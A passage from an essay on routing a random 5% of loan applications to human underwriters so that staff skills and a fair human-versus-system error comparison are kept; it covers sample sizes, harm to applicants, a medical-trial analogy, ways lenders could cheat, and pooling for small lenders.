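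Unlike letting people choose, the random draw also gives staff and the system the same mix of applicants, so the lender can compare the two fairly, as the car lender did. One year is too short to detect a two-point difference in error rates, because the standard error with 500 human decisions is about 1.5 points. After three years it is about 0.9. Ten lenders that pooled their results could reduce it to about 0.5 in a single year, giving a regulator evidence that none of them could easily gather alone. They would still need to lend to some applicants they would otherwise refuse to learn about wrongful refusals.

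The caseload also makes monoculture a little less severe. If ten lenders used the same system and each left 5% of applications to people, someone who applied to all ten would have about a 40% chance of reaching a person at least once. This chance is a poor substitute for a good appeal, but it helps people who don't know they were wrongly refused.

The arrangement would harm applicants as well as the lender. With the staff's error rate at 12% and the system's at 10%, the 500 applicants would receive about ten more wrong decisions, for the benefit of other people. They would also get a human decision, and if that is worth $10 to each of them, it roughly offsets the harm. Medical trials have a similar problem, and researchers usually accept random assignment only while they are unsure which treatment is better. The same limit should apply here. If the system became far more accurate than people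 at detecting cancer, for example, it would be wrong to give patients less accurate diagnoses to keep doctors in practice, and archived scans would be a better way to train them.

A lender could cheat by sending the 5% to its most junior employee, leaving the score on the screen or redrawing the sample until it contained easy cases. An auditor could check the draw and the access records fairly cheaply. Small lenders are a harder problem, because 5% of 400 applications a year is only 20 files, too few to keep anyone in practice or to measure anything. Several small lenders could share a panel of underwriters, which would also give the industry somewhere to train new ones.
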